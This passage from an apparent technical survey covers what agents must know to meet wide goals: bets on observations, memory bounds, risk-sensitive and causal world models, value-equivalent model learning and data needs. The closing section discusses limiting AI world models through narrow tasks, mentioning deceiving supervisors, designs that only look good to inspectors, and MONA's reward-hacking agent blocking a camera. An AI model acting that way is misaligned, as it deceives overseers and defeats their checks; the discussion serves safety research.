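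The other feature is that the agent is not penalized for time spent wandering. With a time penalty, the best policy would depend on how quickly the agent could return to s, and therefore on the rest of the environment and on what the agent can see. The chances of the two options would then no longer depend on p alone. Cifuentes notes that a time penalty might make the theorem false.

### Bets on future observations

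Nayebi uses goals about observations from the start. A test consists of a sequence of actions and an event, such as "the light turns green within three steps". The agent bets for or against the event, knowing its history of observations and actions so far. The environment then runs the actions, and the agent succeeds if its bet was right. The bet does not affect the environment.

An agent with a low average failure rate must get most of the clear cases right. Suppose the average is 0.04 and half of the tests are clear, meaning that the event has a probability of at least 75% or at most 25%. The agent then bets wrongly in at most 12% of the clear tests.

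These bets don't reveal the probabilities themselves. In Nayebi's example, the agent will see either only zeros, with probability r, or only ones. For any r above ½, the best bet on every test is the same, so an observer can't tell whether r is 0.6 or 0.9. To measure the probability, the observer can offer a choice between betting on the event and taking part in a lottery with a known chance of winning. With K lotteries whose chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share that the agent turns down is an estimate of the event's probability. The mean squared error is at most

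2δ̄ + 1/(4K²)

With ten lotteries, the typical error is at most 0.05 for an optimal agent, but it can be 0.15 for an agent with an average failure rate of 0.01.

This method recovers the probabilities of future observations, but the observer has to repeat it for each history and test. Nayebi shows that a more compact model is possible if a fixed set of tests summarises the history and a linear rule updates the tests' probabilities after each new action and observation. The observer can then recover that rule from bets on these tests and on versions of them one step longer. With either method, the observer cannot distinguish two hidden mechanisms that always produce the same observations.

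The lottery questions, like the questions about counts, come close to asking the agent directly for a probability. Nayebi acknowledges that different tests require different knowledge, and that no theorem can guarantee that an agent will distinguish situations its goals never test.

### What an agent has to remember

An agent that can't see the state has to remember what it has seen. Suppose an animal in a maze passes a sign and later comes to a fork that always looks the same. Food is on the left with probability 0.9 if the sign was green and 0.1 if it was red. An animal that has forgotten the colour has to make the same bet in both cases. If it always bets on the left, its failure rate, measured relative to the best possible bet, is 0 after a green sign and 0.89 after a red one. If it tosses a coin, its failure rate is 0.44 after either sign, so both strategies average 0.44.

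Nayebi proves this in general. If an agent's memory is the same after two histories, and some event has a probability of at least ½ + g after one and at most ½ − g after the other, the agent's average failure rate on that event is at least 2g/(1 + 2g). An agent with a lower average failure rate must therefore have different memories after the two histories. Wentworth's theorem about summaries reached a similar conclusion, but only for agents that play every game optimally. Nayebi's result applies to imperfect agents, but it doesn't require their memories to differ when both probabilities are on the same side of ½.

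Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, studied agents that have to act well in several environments without being told which one they are in. For example, a robot may work in two warehouses that look alike, but at one junction it has to turn left in the first and right in the second. If the robot does nearly optimally in both, its memory at the junction must differ between them. The theorem puts a lower limit on the difference between the two distributions of memory states, measured on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap):

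difference ≥ 1 − 2ε / (ρ γ^t G)

Here ε is the agent's largest loss in value in either environment, ρ is the probability that a good agent passes through the junction, t is the time when it arrives there, and G is the loss from turning the wrong way. With ε = 0.05, ρ = 1, G = 1 and γ = 0.9, the difference is at least 0.71 if the robot arrives after ten steps. If it arrives after 30 steps, the formula gives a negative number and therefore no useful lower bound, because the discounted loss from a wrong turn is then smaller than the loss we allow.

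Two environments can also have different transition probabilities and still require the same actions. In that case, the theorem doesn't show that the agent must remember which one it is in, just as a value-equivalent model can ignore differences that don't affect any update in the task set.

To recover transition probabilities from memory, Yamin and colleagues add a second family of goals. Under each of these goals, an action's value equals the expected value of some function at the next state, as in the tests for value equivalence. If the agent's memory is sufficient to predict these values for a rich set of functions, an observer can use it to decode the transition probabilities for the agent's current state. With fewer functions, the observer can recover only the aspects of those probabilities that the functions measure. The theorem assumes that the memory is sufficient, and doing well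 on the original goals doesn't guarantee this.

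## Risk and changed environments ask for more than transition probabilities

The demands so far concerned averages or chances of success in a fixed environment. An agent may also have to avoid bad outcomes or act well after the environment has changed. A model can have all the right transition probabilities and still fail to meet these demands.

### Equal averages, different risks

Suppose one action pays 0 or 10 with equal probability, and the only alternative always pays 4. A model predicts that the first action always pays 5 and the second always pays 4. Every policy has the correct average return in this model, so the model is properly value equivalent. An agent that wants the highest average return correctly takes the gamble. A more cautious agent might compare actions by the average of their worst half of outcomes. For the gamble that average is 0, so this agent should take the 4. In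 the model the average is 5, so an agent that plans with the model takes the gamble.

The model's transition probabilities can be exactly right in this example because all the randomness is in the reward. If 0 and 10 were instead fixed rewards in two different states, and the action led to each state half the time, a model with the true transition probabilities would also get the spread of rewards right.

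Kastner, Erdogdu and Farahmand (2023) studied risk-sensitive reinforcement learning in *Distributional Model Equivalence for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*. A risk measure assigns a number to a distribution of returns, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest number. The mean–variance measure is the average return minus λ times the variance, where a larger λ means more caution. Conditional value at risk is the average of the worst fraction τ of returns, so τ = 0.5 gives the average of the worst half and τ = 1 gives the ordinary average.

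Kastner and his co-authors prove that proper value equivalence guarantees a good plan only for risk measures that are increasing functions of the average return. If a measure rates two distributions with the same average differently, we can make them the payoffs of two actions. A model that replaces both payoffs with their average is properly value equivalent, but it gives the agent no reason to choose the better action.

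The possible loss grows with the agent's caution. In another of their examples, one action always gives a reward of 0 and the other gives 1 or −1 with equal probability at every step. With γ = 0.5, the discounted return from always gambling is equally likely to be anywhere between −2 and 2. A model in which both actions give 0 is properly value equivalent. An agent that gambles because of this model loses 2(1 − τ), which is 1 if it cares about the worst half of returns and 1.8 if it cares about the worst tenth. The actions have equal value in the model, so the agent might choose the safe one by luck, but a tiny bonus for gambling would break the tie and barely change the loss.

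### Matching the distribution of returns

The remedy is to require that every policy have the same distribution of returns in the model as in the environment. Kastner and colleagues prove that a policy that is optimal for a given risk measure in such a model is also optimal for that measure in the environment, because a risk measure depends only on the distribution of returns.

Requiring a model to match the distribution of returns narrows the set of admissible models even if there is only one reward function. In an earlier example, an action could lead to three permanent states with rewards of 0, 1 and 3 per step, and a model with the wrong probabilities gave every policy its correct value at every discount factor. Suppose the starting state gives no reward. An agent that keeps taking the action then has a total return of exactly 0 one time in three in the environment but one time in six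 in the model, so the model is ruled out. If two of the permanent states had the same reward, a model with the wrong probabilities could still be admissible, because shifting probability between those two states would not change the distribution of returns.

A computer cannot store an arbitrary distribution exactly, so Kastner and colleagues also define a weaker demand, that the model match only chosen statistics of the returns. If the model matches the average return and the average squared return, it also has the right variance. The table shows three payoffs with the same average.

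| Payoff | Average | Variance | Average minus 0.1 × variance | Average of the worst half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 for certain | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0 or 10, equally likely | 5 | 25 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 2.5 with probability 0.8, otherwise 15 | 5 | 25 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A model that replaces the second payoff with the third has the right mean and variance, so it is good enough for the mean–variance measure, but not for an agent that cares about the worst half of outcomes. This agent should prefer a certain payoff of 2 to the gamble, but under the model, the gamble is worth 2.5 to it.

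The paper's theorem covers risk measures that are weighted sums of the chosen statistics plus a constant. Read literally, the theorem excludes the mean–variance measure, because the variance contains the square of the mean. The paper still correctly lists this measure as covered, since the proof works for any risk measure that can be calculated from the matched statistics.

Their experiments went beyond what the theorem covers. In three small grid environments, they trained models to match the first two statistics and then planned for the worst half of returns. One was a Four Rooms grid with risky squares, where moving as intended earned a small bonus and slipping brought a large penalty. These models' plans did better than those from properly value equivalent models in all three.

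They also trained agents on simulated prices to decide when to exercise a stock option, then tested the agents on real prices of ten stocks from 2016 to 2019. After 10,000 interactions, adding a model that matched return statistics improved an existing model-free method at every caution level τ below about 0.8. Adding a properly value equivalent model did not help the more cautious agents.

All these results compare policies that depend only on the current state. For many risk measures, a policy that also takes past rewards into account can do better. For example, a gambler who wants to finish with at least 10 should stop taking risks once she has 10.

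### What an agent needs to know to handle a change

A clinic records whether each patient has a high level of a certain blood marker and whether they have a certain disease. The table shows the proportion of patients in each group.

| | Disease | No disease |
|---|---|---|
| High marker | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Low marker | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The marker could cause the disease, or the disease could raise the marker. Suppose a change in diet gives everyone a high marker. If the marker causes the disease, 75% of patients will have it, since that is the rate among patients with a high marker. If the disease raises the marker, the rate stays at 40%. A doctor who scores a point for each correct guess should guess "disease" in the first case and "no disease" in the second. Both explanations fit the table equally well, so she cannot tell from the records alone which guess to make.

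A causal Bayesian network contains the missing information. It is a diagram with an arrow from each variable to its direct effects, together with the probabilities of each variable given its direct causes. To predict the result of an outside change to one variable, we replace that variable's probabilities and keep the rest unchanged.

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that an agent that copes with a wide enough range of changes must have learned an approximation of this network. Their agent observes some of the variables, makes one decision and receives a utility between 0 and 1. It knows which change has occurred but cannot retrain. Its regret is at most δ after any change.

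The changes include fixing a variable at some value, shifting or swapping its values, merging several values into one, hiding some of the agent's observations, and choosing between changes at random. The agent must cope with such changes to every variable, including those it cannot observe. None of the changes depends on the value of another variable, so defining them doesn't require knowing which way the arrows point. They do not include introducing new variables or changing which cases the agent sees.

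The theorem assumes that the decision doesn't affect the environment, just as the doctor's guess doesn't affect the disease. It also assumes that no single policy is best for all probabilities, and that the observer knows the variables and the utility function.

### Recovering the network from the agent's choices

The observer can find the effect of the diet by mixing two changes. With probability q, everyone's marker becomes high. Otherwise, everyone is cured. The agent knows q but not which of the two changes happened. If the marker causes the disease, the chance that a patient has it is 0.75q, so an optimal agent switches from guessing "no disease" to guessing "disease" at q = 2/3. The observer doesn't know the 0.75, but calculates it from the switch:

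chance of disease with a high marker = 1/(2q*) = 0.75

where q* is the value of q at the switch. For other utilities, the switch gives the difference in expected utility between the two decisions:

difference after the change = Δ₀ (1 − 1/q*)

Here Δ₀ is the same difference when every variable has a fixed value, and it follows from the utility function. In the example, Δ₀ is 1, and the original difference is −0.5 because "no disease" is right 25% of the time and "disease" is right 75% of the time.

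The observer then repeats the test for a low marker, which gives a 1/6 chance of disease. The two answers differ, so there is an arrow from the marker to the disease. If the disease raised the marker instead, both answers would be 0.4.

In larger networks, the observer starts with the variables that directly affect the utility and works backwards to their causes. An online explanation, *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, describes this as an induction over the variables upstream of the utility. At each step, the observer fixes all variables except the one under study and those on a path from it to the utility. The probabilities along that path are already known, so the switch gives one equation with one unknown. The observer uses a similar method to recover variables that affect only the agent's observations, hiding all but one of the observations. With ten binary variables,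 the observer may need to find up to 10 × 2⁹ = 5,120 probabilities, each requiring its own search for a switch.

The theorem holds for almost all environments. Richens and Everitt give an exception in which a variable changes how widely the utility varies but not its average. An agent that maximizes average utility can ignore such a variable, although a cautious agent might have to react to it.

### How the error grows with regret

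An agent with regret can switch too early or too late. The error in the estimated difference is at most

δ (1 − difference/Δ₀)

plus terms of order δ². In the example, this is 1.5δ, and the error in the probability is half as large. With δ = 0.1, the observer's estimate of the 0.75 can be anywhere from 0.68 to 0.83.

Errors can be much larger for weak causes. Suppose 60% of people carry a gene that raises the chance of a disease from 48% to 52%. Even if the observer knows both chances exactly, the choices of an agent with a regret of only 0.01 can put the estimated share of carriers anywhere from 47% to 73%. The proof's method can also miss an arrow as weak as the one from the gene to the disease unless the regret is below about 0.02. Richens and Everitt's procedure leaves out any arrow it cannot confirm, so the recovered diagram can have too few arrows but never a false one.

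They also prove the converse, that an agent with an approximate network can find policies with regret proportional to the network's errors. An agent that plans with a slightly wrong network therefore has low regret after every change, and its choices reveal only its own network, so no method of questioning it can do better than an error proportional to δ. In the theorem on goals, by contrast, longer goals reduce the error even if the failure rate stays the same.

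The result also means that no algorithm can guarantee that an agent trained only on the clinic's records will cope with the change in diet, because the records fit both causal directions. Data from a changed population can show which direction is right, even without diagnoses. For example, if a vaccine prevents the disease and marker levels also fall, the disease must have been raising the marker.

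### Why new goals demand less than changed environments

To compare this theorem with the theorem on goals, suppose the marker and the disease together form the state of a Markov decision process. Each month, whatever the current state and action, the next state is one of the four combinations in the clinic's table, with the probabilities shown there. The two variables change at the same time.

The transition probabilities are the same whether the marker causes the disease or the disease raises the marker. Any given policy therefore has the same chance of achieving a given goal in both cases, no matter how many sub-goals the goal contains. An agent can be optimal for all goals without knowing the direction of causation, and an observer who recovers every transition probability exactly still doesn't know it. After the change in diet, however, the chance of disease is 75% in one case and 40%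 in the other, so an agent that has to do well after the change needs to know the direction. Richens and colleagues note the same limit to their theorem on goals. The causal relation between two such variables can't be identified from the transition probabilities, but an agent needs it to adapt to new environments.

The example depends on what the agent can do. If one of its actions gave the patient a high marker and changed nothing else directly, the transition probabilities for that action would show whether the disease follows. Changed environments require more than transition probabilities because they include changes that none of the agent's own actions can make. The example also depends on the length of a time step. If the agent observed the patient every hour and the marker rose a few hours before the disease appeared, the transition probabilities could reveal the order.

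The opposite implication mostly holds. Richens and Everitt show that the best policies for one utility function, after all the changes, determine the best policies for other utility functions in the same environment, because the policies reveal the network and the network is enough to plan for any utility. But the theorem only covers variables upstream of the original utility. If the clinic also recorded patients' shoe sizes, which did not influence the marker or the disease, an agent could cope with every change in the guessing task and still know nothing about shoe sizes, so it would be unable to plan for a new goal that involved them.

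### When decisions affect the environment

Richens and Everitt assume that decisions don't affect the environment, which excludes most of reinforcement learning, including the decision processes in the theorem on goals. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, prove a version of the result without this assumption and apply it to sequential problems in which the agent sees only part of the state. They also give conditions under which one robust agent is enough to recover the whole network and calculate the best policies for other agents in the same environment.

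A shorter version, *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (2025), describes the algorithm for optimal agents and leaves agents with regret to later work. The observer can reduce the number of questions by entering known causes in advance, but must already know which variables the decision directly affects. The algorithm does not recover the probabilities of those variables. In a Markov decision process, the next state is a direct effect of the action, so it would miss the probabilities that the theorem on goals recovers.

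The paper's worked example mistakenly defines the utility as "D AND Y", where D is the decision and Y is a binary variable. D = 1 would then never be worse than D = 0, which violates the assumption that the best decision depends on the environment. The mistake is small, since the calculations are correct if the utility is 1 whenever D equals Y, as in the clinic example.

Two papers from 2026 use these ideas for other purposes. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* uses a causal model to plan in an environment that has changed in an unknown way, tracking the probabilities of both the possible states and the possible changes. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, which studies whether developers can get an AI to report what it knows about things they cannot observe, adopts the definition of an agent as a function from changes to policies. It calls an agent "robustly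 capable" if its policy is optimal after every change.

Current planners with learned world models are far from meeting this standard. *stable-worldmodel* (2026) reports that success rates fell sharply for most models even after mild visual changes. The theorems therefore don't apply to these planners, and the failures don't show whether the models lack causal knowledge or misread unfamiliar images.

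Knowing the causal direction in advance can help an agent retrain faster after a change, though an agent that can retrain doesn't need to know it. Suppose the marker causes the disease and the diet raises the share of patients with a high marker from 40% to 90%. An agent that models the disease as an effect of the marker has to update only this share. An agent that models the marker as an effect of the disease has to update three numbers: the disease rate rises from 40% to 69%, the share of sick patients with a high marker from 75% to 98%, and the share of healthy patients with a high marker from 17% to 73%. *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models* (2020) shows that the causal model adapts much faster when the change affects the cause.

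## What wide demands cost when capacity and data are limited

Adding tests narrows the admissible models toward the true one only if the agent can represent the true model. If it can't, a rich enough set of tests leaves no admissible model, and the agent has to accept some errors to avoid others. Most learned models are in this position, because a network of fixed size rarely reproduces a complex environment exactly. Limited data causes a similar problem, since the agent knows the true updates only approximately.

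### When no model passes every test

Take the earlier action with next-state probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), and suppose that the agent can only represent models of the form

((1 − θ)/2, θ, (1 − θ)/2)

with one adjustable number θ between 0 and 1. Such a model always gives states 1 and 3 the same probability, so it can't match the truth. Grimm and colleagues use this restricted form in the supplement to their 2020 paper.

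If the task set contains only the indicator of state 1, the model with θ = 0 passes exactly. The indicator of state 2 requires θ = 0.3, so no model passes both tests. The table shows the model with the smallest sum of squared errors on each task set.

| States whose indicators are in the task set | Best model | Error for state 1 | Error for state 2 | Error for state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.5, 0, 0.5) | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
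| 1 and 2 | (0.38, 0.24, 0.38) | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0.35, 0.3, 0.35) | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 |

Each wider task set makes the prediction for state 1 worse, so an agent that needs only that prediction should not train its model on the other two.

### The likeliest model can be the wrong one

Maximum likelihood sets θ to 0.3 here whatever the task set is, even with unlimited data. This gives the model in the last row. If only state 1 matters, that model predicts a probability of 0.35, although the agent could represent a model that predicts the correct value of 0.5.

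Proposition 3 in the 2020 paper states that the maximum-likelihood model may fail to be value equivalent even if the agent's collection contains a model that is. The proof uses a model of n states with one adjustable number per state, the probability of staying there. The model divides the remaining probability equally among the other states. Maximum likelihood gets the probability of staying right, but value equivalence for a task set that contains only the indicator of state i requires the right probability of moving to i. The printed formula for the value-equivalent model uses the probability of staying in i where it should use the probability of moving there from each other state. With that correction, an equivalent model exists if no other state leads to i with probability above 1/(n − 1).

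The wrong model can also lead to a wrong action. In an environment from an earlier section, every arrival in state 1 earns a reward of 1, and states 2 and 3 always lead back to state 1. From state 1, action a leads to states 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and action b leads to them with probabilities 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. Grimm and colleagues fit the restricted model to both actions.

| | Chance that a leads to state 1 | Chance that b leads to state 1 | Action chosen |
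|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | 0.6 | 0.4 | a |
| Maximum likelihood | 0.3 | 0.4 | b |
| Value-equivalence loss | 0.5 | 0.4 | a |

No model of this form can give the 0.6, so the value-equivalence loss is not zero either, but the model that minimizes it still ranks the actions correctly. With γ = 0.9, always choosing a from state 1 is worth 7.06 and always choosing b is worth 6.10, so an agent that uses the maximum-likelihood model loses about 14% of its return.

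The example assumes that the agent calculates its expected reward from the model's transition probabilities. If it had learned the average reward of each action separately (0.6 for a and 0.4 for b), it would choose a with either model.

### The 2020 experiments

Grimm and colleagues compared the two losses in three environments. Four Rooms is the 68-square grid from earlier sections. In Catch, the agent moves a paddle to intercept a falling ball. In Cart-pole, it pushes a cart to keep a pole upright. In each environment, they collected a million transitions with random actions, fitted a model with each loss, planned with each model, and measured how well the resulting policy did in the true environment. They repeated every experiment 30 times.

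The experiments limited the models' capacity by limiting their rank. In the two grid environments, a model of rank k sends every transition through one of k hubs. The probability of each hub depends on the current state, and the probability of each next state depends only on the hub. For Catch, a rank of 20 leaves 9,730 adjustable parameters per action, compared with 62,250 without the limit. In Cart-pole, the model was a neural network, and the limit applied to the rank of its weight matrices.

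| Environment | States | Ranks tested | Functions in the task set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Rooms | 68 | 18 to 68 | 3 to 40 value functions, or indicators of 10 to 60 clusters of states |
| Catch | 250 | 20 to 250 | 3 to 40 value functions, or indicators of 20 to 250 clusters of states |
| Cart-pole | infinitely many (five numbers each) | 2 to 16 | 5 random neural networks, redrawn at every training step |

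The value functions were those of randomly chosen deterministic policies. The clusters and networks represented the functions the agent could use during planning. In Cart-pole, which is deterministic, the model trained without regard to the task set minimized the squared error of the predicted next state instead of maximizing a likelihood.

Grimm and colleagues report that models trained on true value functions led to better policies than models trained by maximum likelihood in every setting they show, with the largest advantage at low rank. They also report large advantages for models trained on functions the agent could represent.

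The experiments in the grid environments mainly measure the effect of capacity, because data was plentiful. A million transitions come to about 3,700 per state–action pair in Four Rooms and 1,300 in Catch. The tests on value functions also gave the value-equivalent models information that a learning agent would not have, since the researchers calculated those functions from the true environment. The tests with clusters and random networks did not need this information.

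A low rank can be enough for a narrow task set. If there is only one function, a model with two hubs can match its expected values exactly in an environment of any size. One hub always leads to the state where the function is highest, and the other to the state where it is lowest. Every true expected value lies between these two extremes, so some mixture of the hubs reproduces it. For the function (10, 4, 0) and the true value 6.2, this gives the model (0.62, 0, 0.38), an endpoint of the line of admissible models in an earlier section. Each additional function usually requires more hubs.

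### Value-aware model learning

The idea of fitting a model to its later use is older than value equivalence. Farahmand, Barreto and Nikovski developed value-aware model learning in papers of 2013 and 2017. Their loss takes a set of functions V and measures the error on the worst of them:

max over v in V of | Σ_s′ [p̂(s′) − p(s′)] v(s′) |²

averaged over states and actions. Value equivalence instead adds up the errors over all functions in the task set. With the indicators of states 1 and 2, the worst-case loss picks θ = 0.2 in the restricted model above, which gives errors of 0.1 on both functions, against 0.12 and 0.06 for the sum of squares.

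The choice of V determines which errors the loss penalizes. If V contains every function between 0 and 1, the worst-case error is half the total absolute difference in probabilities, so the loss penalizes errors in the probability of any state. A narrower choice is the set of functions that change by at most 1 per unit of distance between states. The largest error over these functions is the Wasserstein distance, the least total movement of probability that turns one distribution into the other. On a grid, predicting the square next to the true one then gives an error of 1, and predicting a square ten steps away gives an error of 10, whereas the first choice of V gives both mistakes the same error. Asadi and colleagues proved in 2018 that the narrower choice makes value-aware learning equivalent to minimizing the Wasserstein distance. The survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*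 (Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues, 2026) describes the same connection between Wasserstein losses and worst-case errors in value.

Later versions used fewer functions. In 2018, Farahmand dropped the worst case and used only the functions that the planner produces during value iteration, which repeatedly applies the Bellman update with the best action in each state. Voelcker and colleagues (2021) noted that the agent's value estimate may be meaningless at a predicted state the agent has never visited, so they used only the slope of the value function at the real next state. Their loss multiplies each prediction error by the slope and squares the result. If value rises by 10 per metre of position and by 0.1 per unit of brightness, an error of 0.1 adds 1 to the loss in position and 0.0001 in brightness.

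### Sampled predictions in random environments

Many of these methods draw one next state from the model and compare its value with that of the next state in the data, instead of calculating the model's expected value. As an earlier section showed, this shortcut can give the wrong values in random environments. According to *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (2025), it can also give the wrong model.

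The three-state example shows what happens to the model. Under the true probabilities, the function (10, 4, 0) has mean 6.2 and variance 16.36. The average loss on sampled states works out as

[average of (v(ŝ) − 6.2)² over the model's predictions ŝ] + 16.36

The true model has a loss of 16.36 + 16.36 = 32.7. A model that always predicts state 2 has a lower loss, 4.84 + 16.36 = 21.2, although its expected value is 4 instead of the correct 6.2. The loss is lowest for the model that puts all its probability on the state whose value is closest to the mean, so training favours deterministic models even if the environment is random. Adding more data or capacity doesn't change this.

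One way to remove the bias is to draw two independent states from the model and multiply their errors:

[v(ŝ₁) − v(s′)] × [v(ŝ₂) − v(s′)]

The average of this product is (mean under the model − 6.2)² + 16.36. The true model now scores 16.4, as does every model on the line of admissible models, while the deterministic model scores 21.2.

Grimm and colleagues avoided the problem in their 2020 grid experiments by calculating the model's expected value in full. They note that nearly all earlier large-scale methods related to value equivalence use samples instead. Sampling does no harm when the environment and the model are both deterministic, because both variances are zero.

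### Approximate value equivalence

Exact value equivalence excludes even models that narrowly fail a test. *Approximate Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and Singh, 2022) instead admits a model if, for every policy and function in the task set, the result of k updates differs from the true result by at most ε in every state. Increasing ε admits more models, but adding policies or functions still admits fewer.

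If the task set contains every policy, they show that an agent that plans with such a model has a regret of at most

2/(1 − γ^k) × min over c ≥ 1 of [ c ε + 2 γ^k β_c ]

The first factor covers the accumulation of errors over time, and the 2 appears because the planner can overestimate one policy and underestimate another. The bracket contains the error on the tested functions and the error from functions that the task set leaves out. Here β_c is the largest distance between any policy's value function and the nearest weighted sum of the functions in the task set. The weights must add up to 1, and their absolute values may add up to at most c. (The first condition closes the gap in the 2020 proof, which allowed any weights even if the agent doesn't know the rewards.)

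Larger weights make more functions reachable but also magnify the model's errors. If a model overestimates v by ε and underestimates w by ε, it overestimates 2v − w by 3ε. Suppose γ = 0.9, k = 1 and ε = 0.05, with the distances given in the table.

| c | Distance β_c | Error on tested functions, c ε | Error from missing functions | Bound on regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.9 | 19 |
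| 3 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 6.6 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.036 | 10.7 |

The best of these bounds is 6.6, which is large if rewards lie between 0 and 1, since the highest possible value is then 10. The bound is more useful for showing which errors matter than for predicting performance.

The bound also covers task sets built from estimated value functions, which are all a learning agent has. If the estimates are off by at most e, the bound becomes 2(ε + 2γ^k e)/(1 − γ^k). With ε = e = 0.05 and the other numbers as before, it is 2.8. At these values, an error in the estimates adds nearly twice as much to the bound as an equal error in the model.

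For an agent with limited capacity, ε depends on the task set. Adding functions reduces the distance β_c but makes them harder to fit together, so ε rises. Grimm and colleagues tested this in Four Rooms by training models with ranks from 1 to 101 on between 1 and 19 functions. Each function gave every state a random value between −10 and 10. At low rank, models trained on fewer functions sometimes led to better plans than models trained on more.

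The experiment is small, with ten runs per setting in one environment, and random functions do not resemble value functions. But its result agrees with the 2021 finding that low-rank models trained only on deterministic policies led to better plans than models that also had to be accurate for random policies.

### How much data each task set needs

Even an agent that can represent the true model needs more data for a wider task set. Suppose an action leads to each of 100 states with equal probability, and the agent estimates its effect by counting how often each next state occurs. To estimate the expected value of one function, it averages the function over the transitions it has seen. For a function that is 1 in half of the states and 0 in the others, 16 transitions bring the typical error down to 0.1, regardless of the number of states.

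Sixteen transitions are far too few if the model has to be right about every function with values between 0 and 1. The agent has seen at most 16 of the 100 states, and its model gives the others a probability of zero. If the reward is 1 for arriving in a state the agent has seen and 0 elsewhere, the model predicts an average reward of 1, while the true average is at most 0.16. The agent would then wrongly turn down a guaranteed reward of 0.5.

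The number of transitions that brings the average of the largest error down to ε is approximately

1/(2π ε²) for one function, and (|S| − 1)/(2π ε²) for every function

These formulas assume, as above, that all next states are equally likely and that the single function splits them in half. The ratio |S| − 1 is the number of free probabilities in one row of the transition table, and also the number of functions needed to identify the row. An agent that has to be right about every function must estimate all of these probabilities, while an agent with one function only has to estimate one average.

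A list of N functions lies in between. Each function adds another chance of an unlucky sample, but large errors are so rare that the data needed grows only with the logarithm of N. The table gives the numbers for ε = 0.1 in an environment with 100 states and four actions, or 400 state–action pairs. The last column shows how the number of episodes grows with the number of states S and actions A in known results for agents that have to explore. It leaves out the effects of accuracy, episode length and minor factors.

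| Task set | Transitions per pair | Transitions in total | Growth when exploring |
|---|---|---|---|
| One function or reward | 16 | 6,400 | S × A |
| 1,000 functions or rewards, fixed in advance | about 300 | about 120,000 | S × A × log N |
| Every function or reward | about 1,600 | about 630,000 | S² × A |

Doubling the number of states doubles the total in the first two rows and quadruples it in the last. These totals cover only single updates. Planning over many steps requires smaller errors in each update, which raises the totals in all three rows.

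Counting transitions this way also assumes that the agent can try any action in any state. In practice it must first reach that state, without knowing which states will matter. Jin and colleagues (2020) studied this problem in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent first explores without any reward, then must find a nearly optimal policy for any given reward function. While exploring, it learns to reach each state about as often as possible, except for states that no policy reaches with significant probability. It can ignore those states because they contribute little to any policy's value. The number of episodes needed grows like S² × A, and Jin and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid this growth.

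*Task-agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and Singla, 2020) covers a list of N rewards. The agent explores with all rewards set to zero and a bonus for actions it has rarely tried, and later receives the rewards for each task. The number of episodes it needs grows like S × A × log N. With 100 states, log N doesn't reach 100 until the list contains about 10⁴³ rewards, so any realistic list takes fewer episodes than a guarantee for every reward. But the list must not depend on the data. In the example with 16 transitions, a single reward misled the agent because someone chose it after seeing which states had come up.

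The quadratic growth is a worst case and happens only when actions can lead to a large share of all states. If an action has only four possible next states, about 48 transitions are enough for every function, whatever the size of the environment. The agent doesn't have to know in advance which four they are, because its model gives zero probability to next states it hasn't observed. If the agent knows the environment is deterministic, one transition per state–action pair is enough for every reward.

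## Keeping an AI's tasks narrow to limit its world model

Wide demands force an agent to learn an accurate model. Some AI safety researchers hope to use this connection the other way round, and limit what an AI knows by limiting what it has to do. The argument has four premises:

1. Some dangerous plans, such as deceiving a supervisor, require an accurate model of people, of the AI's overseers or of the wider world.
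2. A task forces an AI to be accurate only about things that affect how well it does the task.
3. Developers can keep an AI's tasks narrow enough that they don't require such a model.
4. An AI doesn't learn what its tasks don't require.

If all four are true, an AI with narrow tasks lacks the knowledge these plans require, whatever its goals are. This is the proposal's main appeal, since nobody knows how to give an advanced AI exactly the right goals.

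### The case for narrow systems

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) imagines advanced AI as a large collection of services, such as translating text or designing a spacecraft, instead of a single general agent. He expects narrow systems to have narrow abilities because off-task abilities use up memory, training time and computation. Developers who optimize a system for a bounded task and penalize its use of resources will therefore remove those abilities. He compares such a system to a race car, which can't carry a load of passengers.

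Kumar and Garrabrant argue that developers should be cautious about AI systems that model people. Suppose an AI designs a transit system for a new city and human inspectors check the design. If the AI knows nothing about the inspectors, a design that looks good to them probably is good. If it models what they approve of, it may have found a design that only looks good.

Suppose one design in ten is good and good designs always pass inspection. If 5% of bad designs also pass, 69% of the designs that pass are good. If knowledge of the inspectors raises that 5% to 50%, the share of passing designs that are good falls to 18%.

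Kumar and Garrabrant also worry that a programming error could make an AI pursue the wrong objective. They would rather that objective concern puzzles than human preferences, where a reversed sign could be disastrous.

According to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), developers could make an agent narrow by training it on a limited dataset or by distilling it from a general model, which means training a smaller system to imitate part of what the larger one does. Such an agent might be safe to operate if its limitations make the risk of losing control small enough. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes a "knowledge-limited" type of safety argument, in which developers argue that a model can't access or infer information beyond its authorized or trained domain.

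The proposal is strongest if it claims only that the AI's world model is inaccurate, not that the AI is completely ignorant, because an inaccurate model may be enough to make a complicated plan fail. Suppose a plan has ten steps, and each depends on correctly predicting how someone will react. The plan works about 90% of the time if each prediction is right 99% of the time, but only about 11% of the time if each is right 80% of the time.

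### Harms that need little knowledge

Some harmful plans don't require a model of people. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) studies reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers didn't want. In one of its grid worlds, the agent is supposed to score with one block, but it can obstruct a camera that the reward depends on and then score twice. To do this, it only needs to know how the camera affects its reward.

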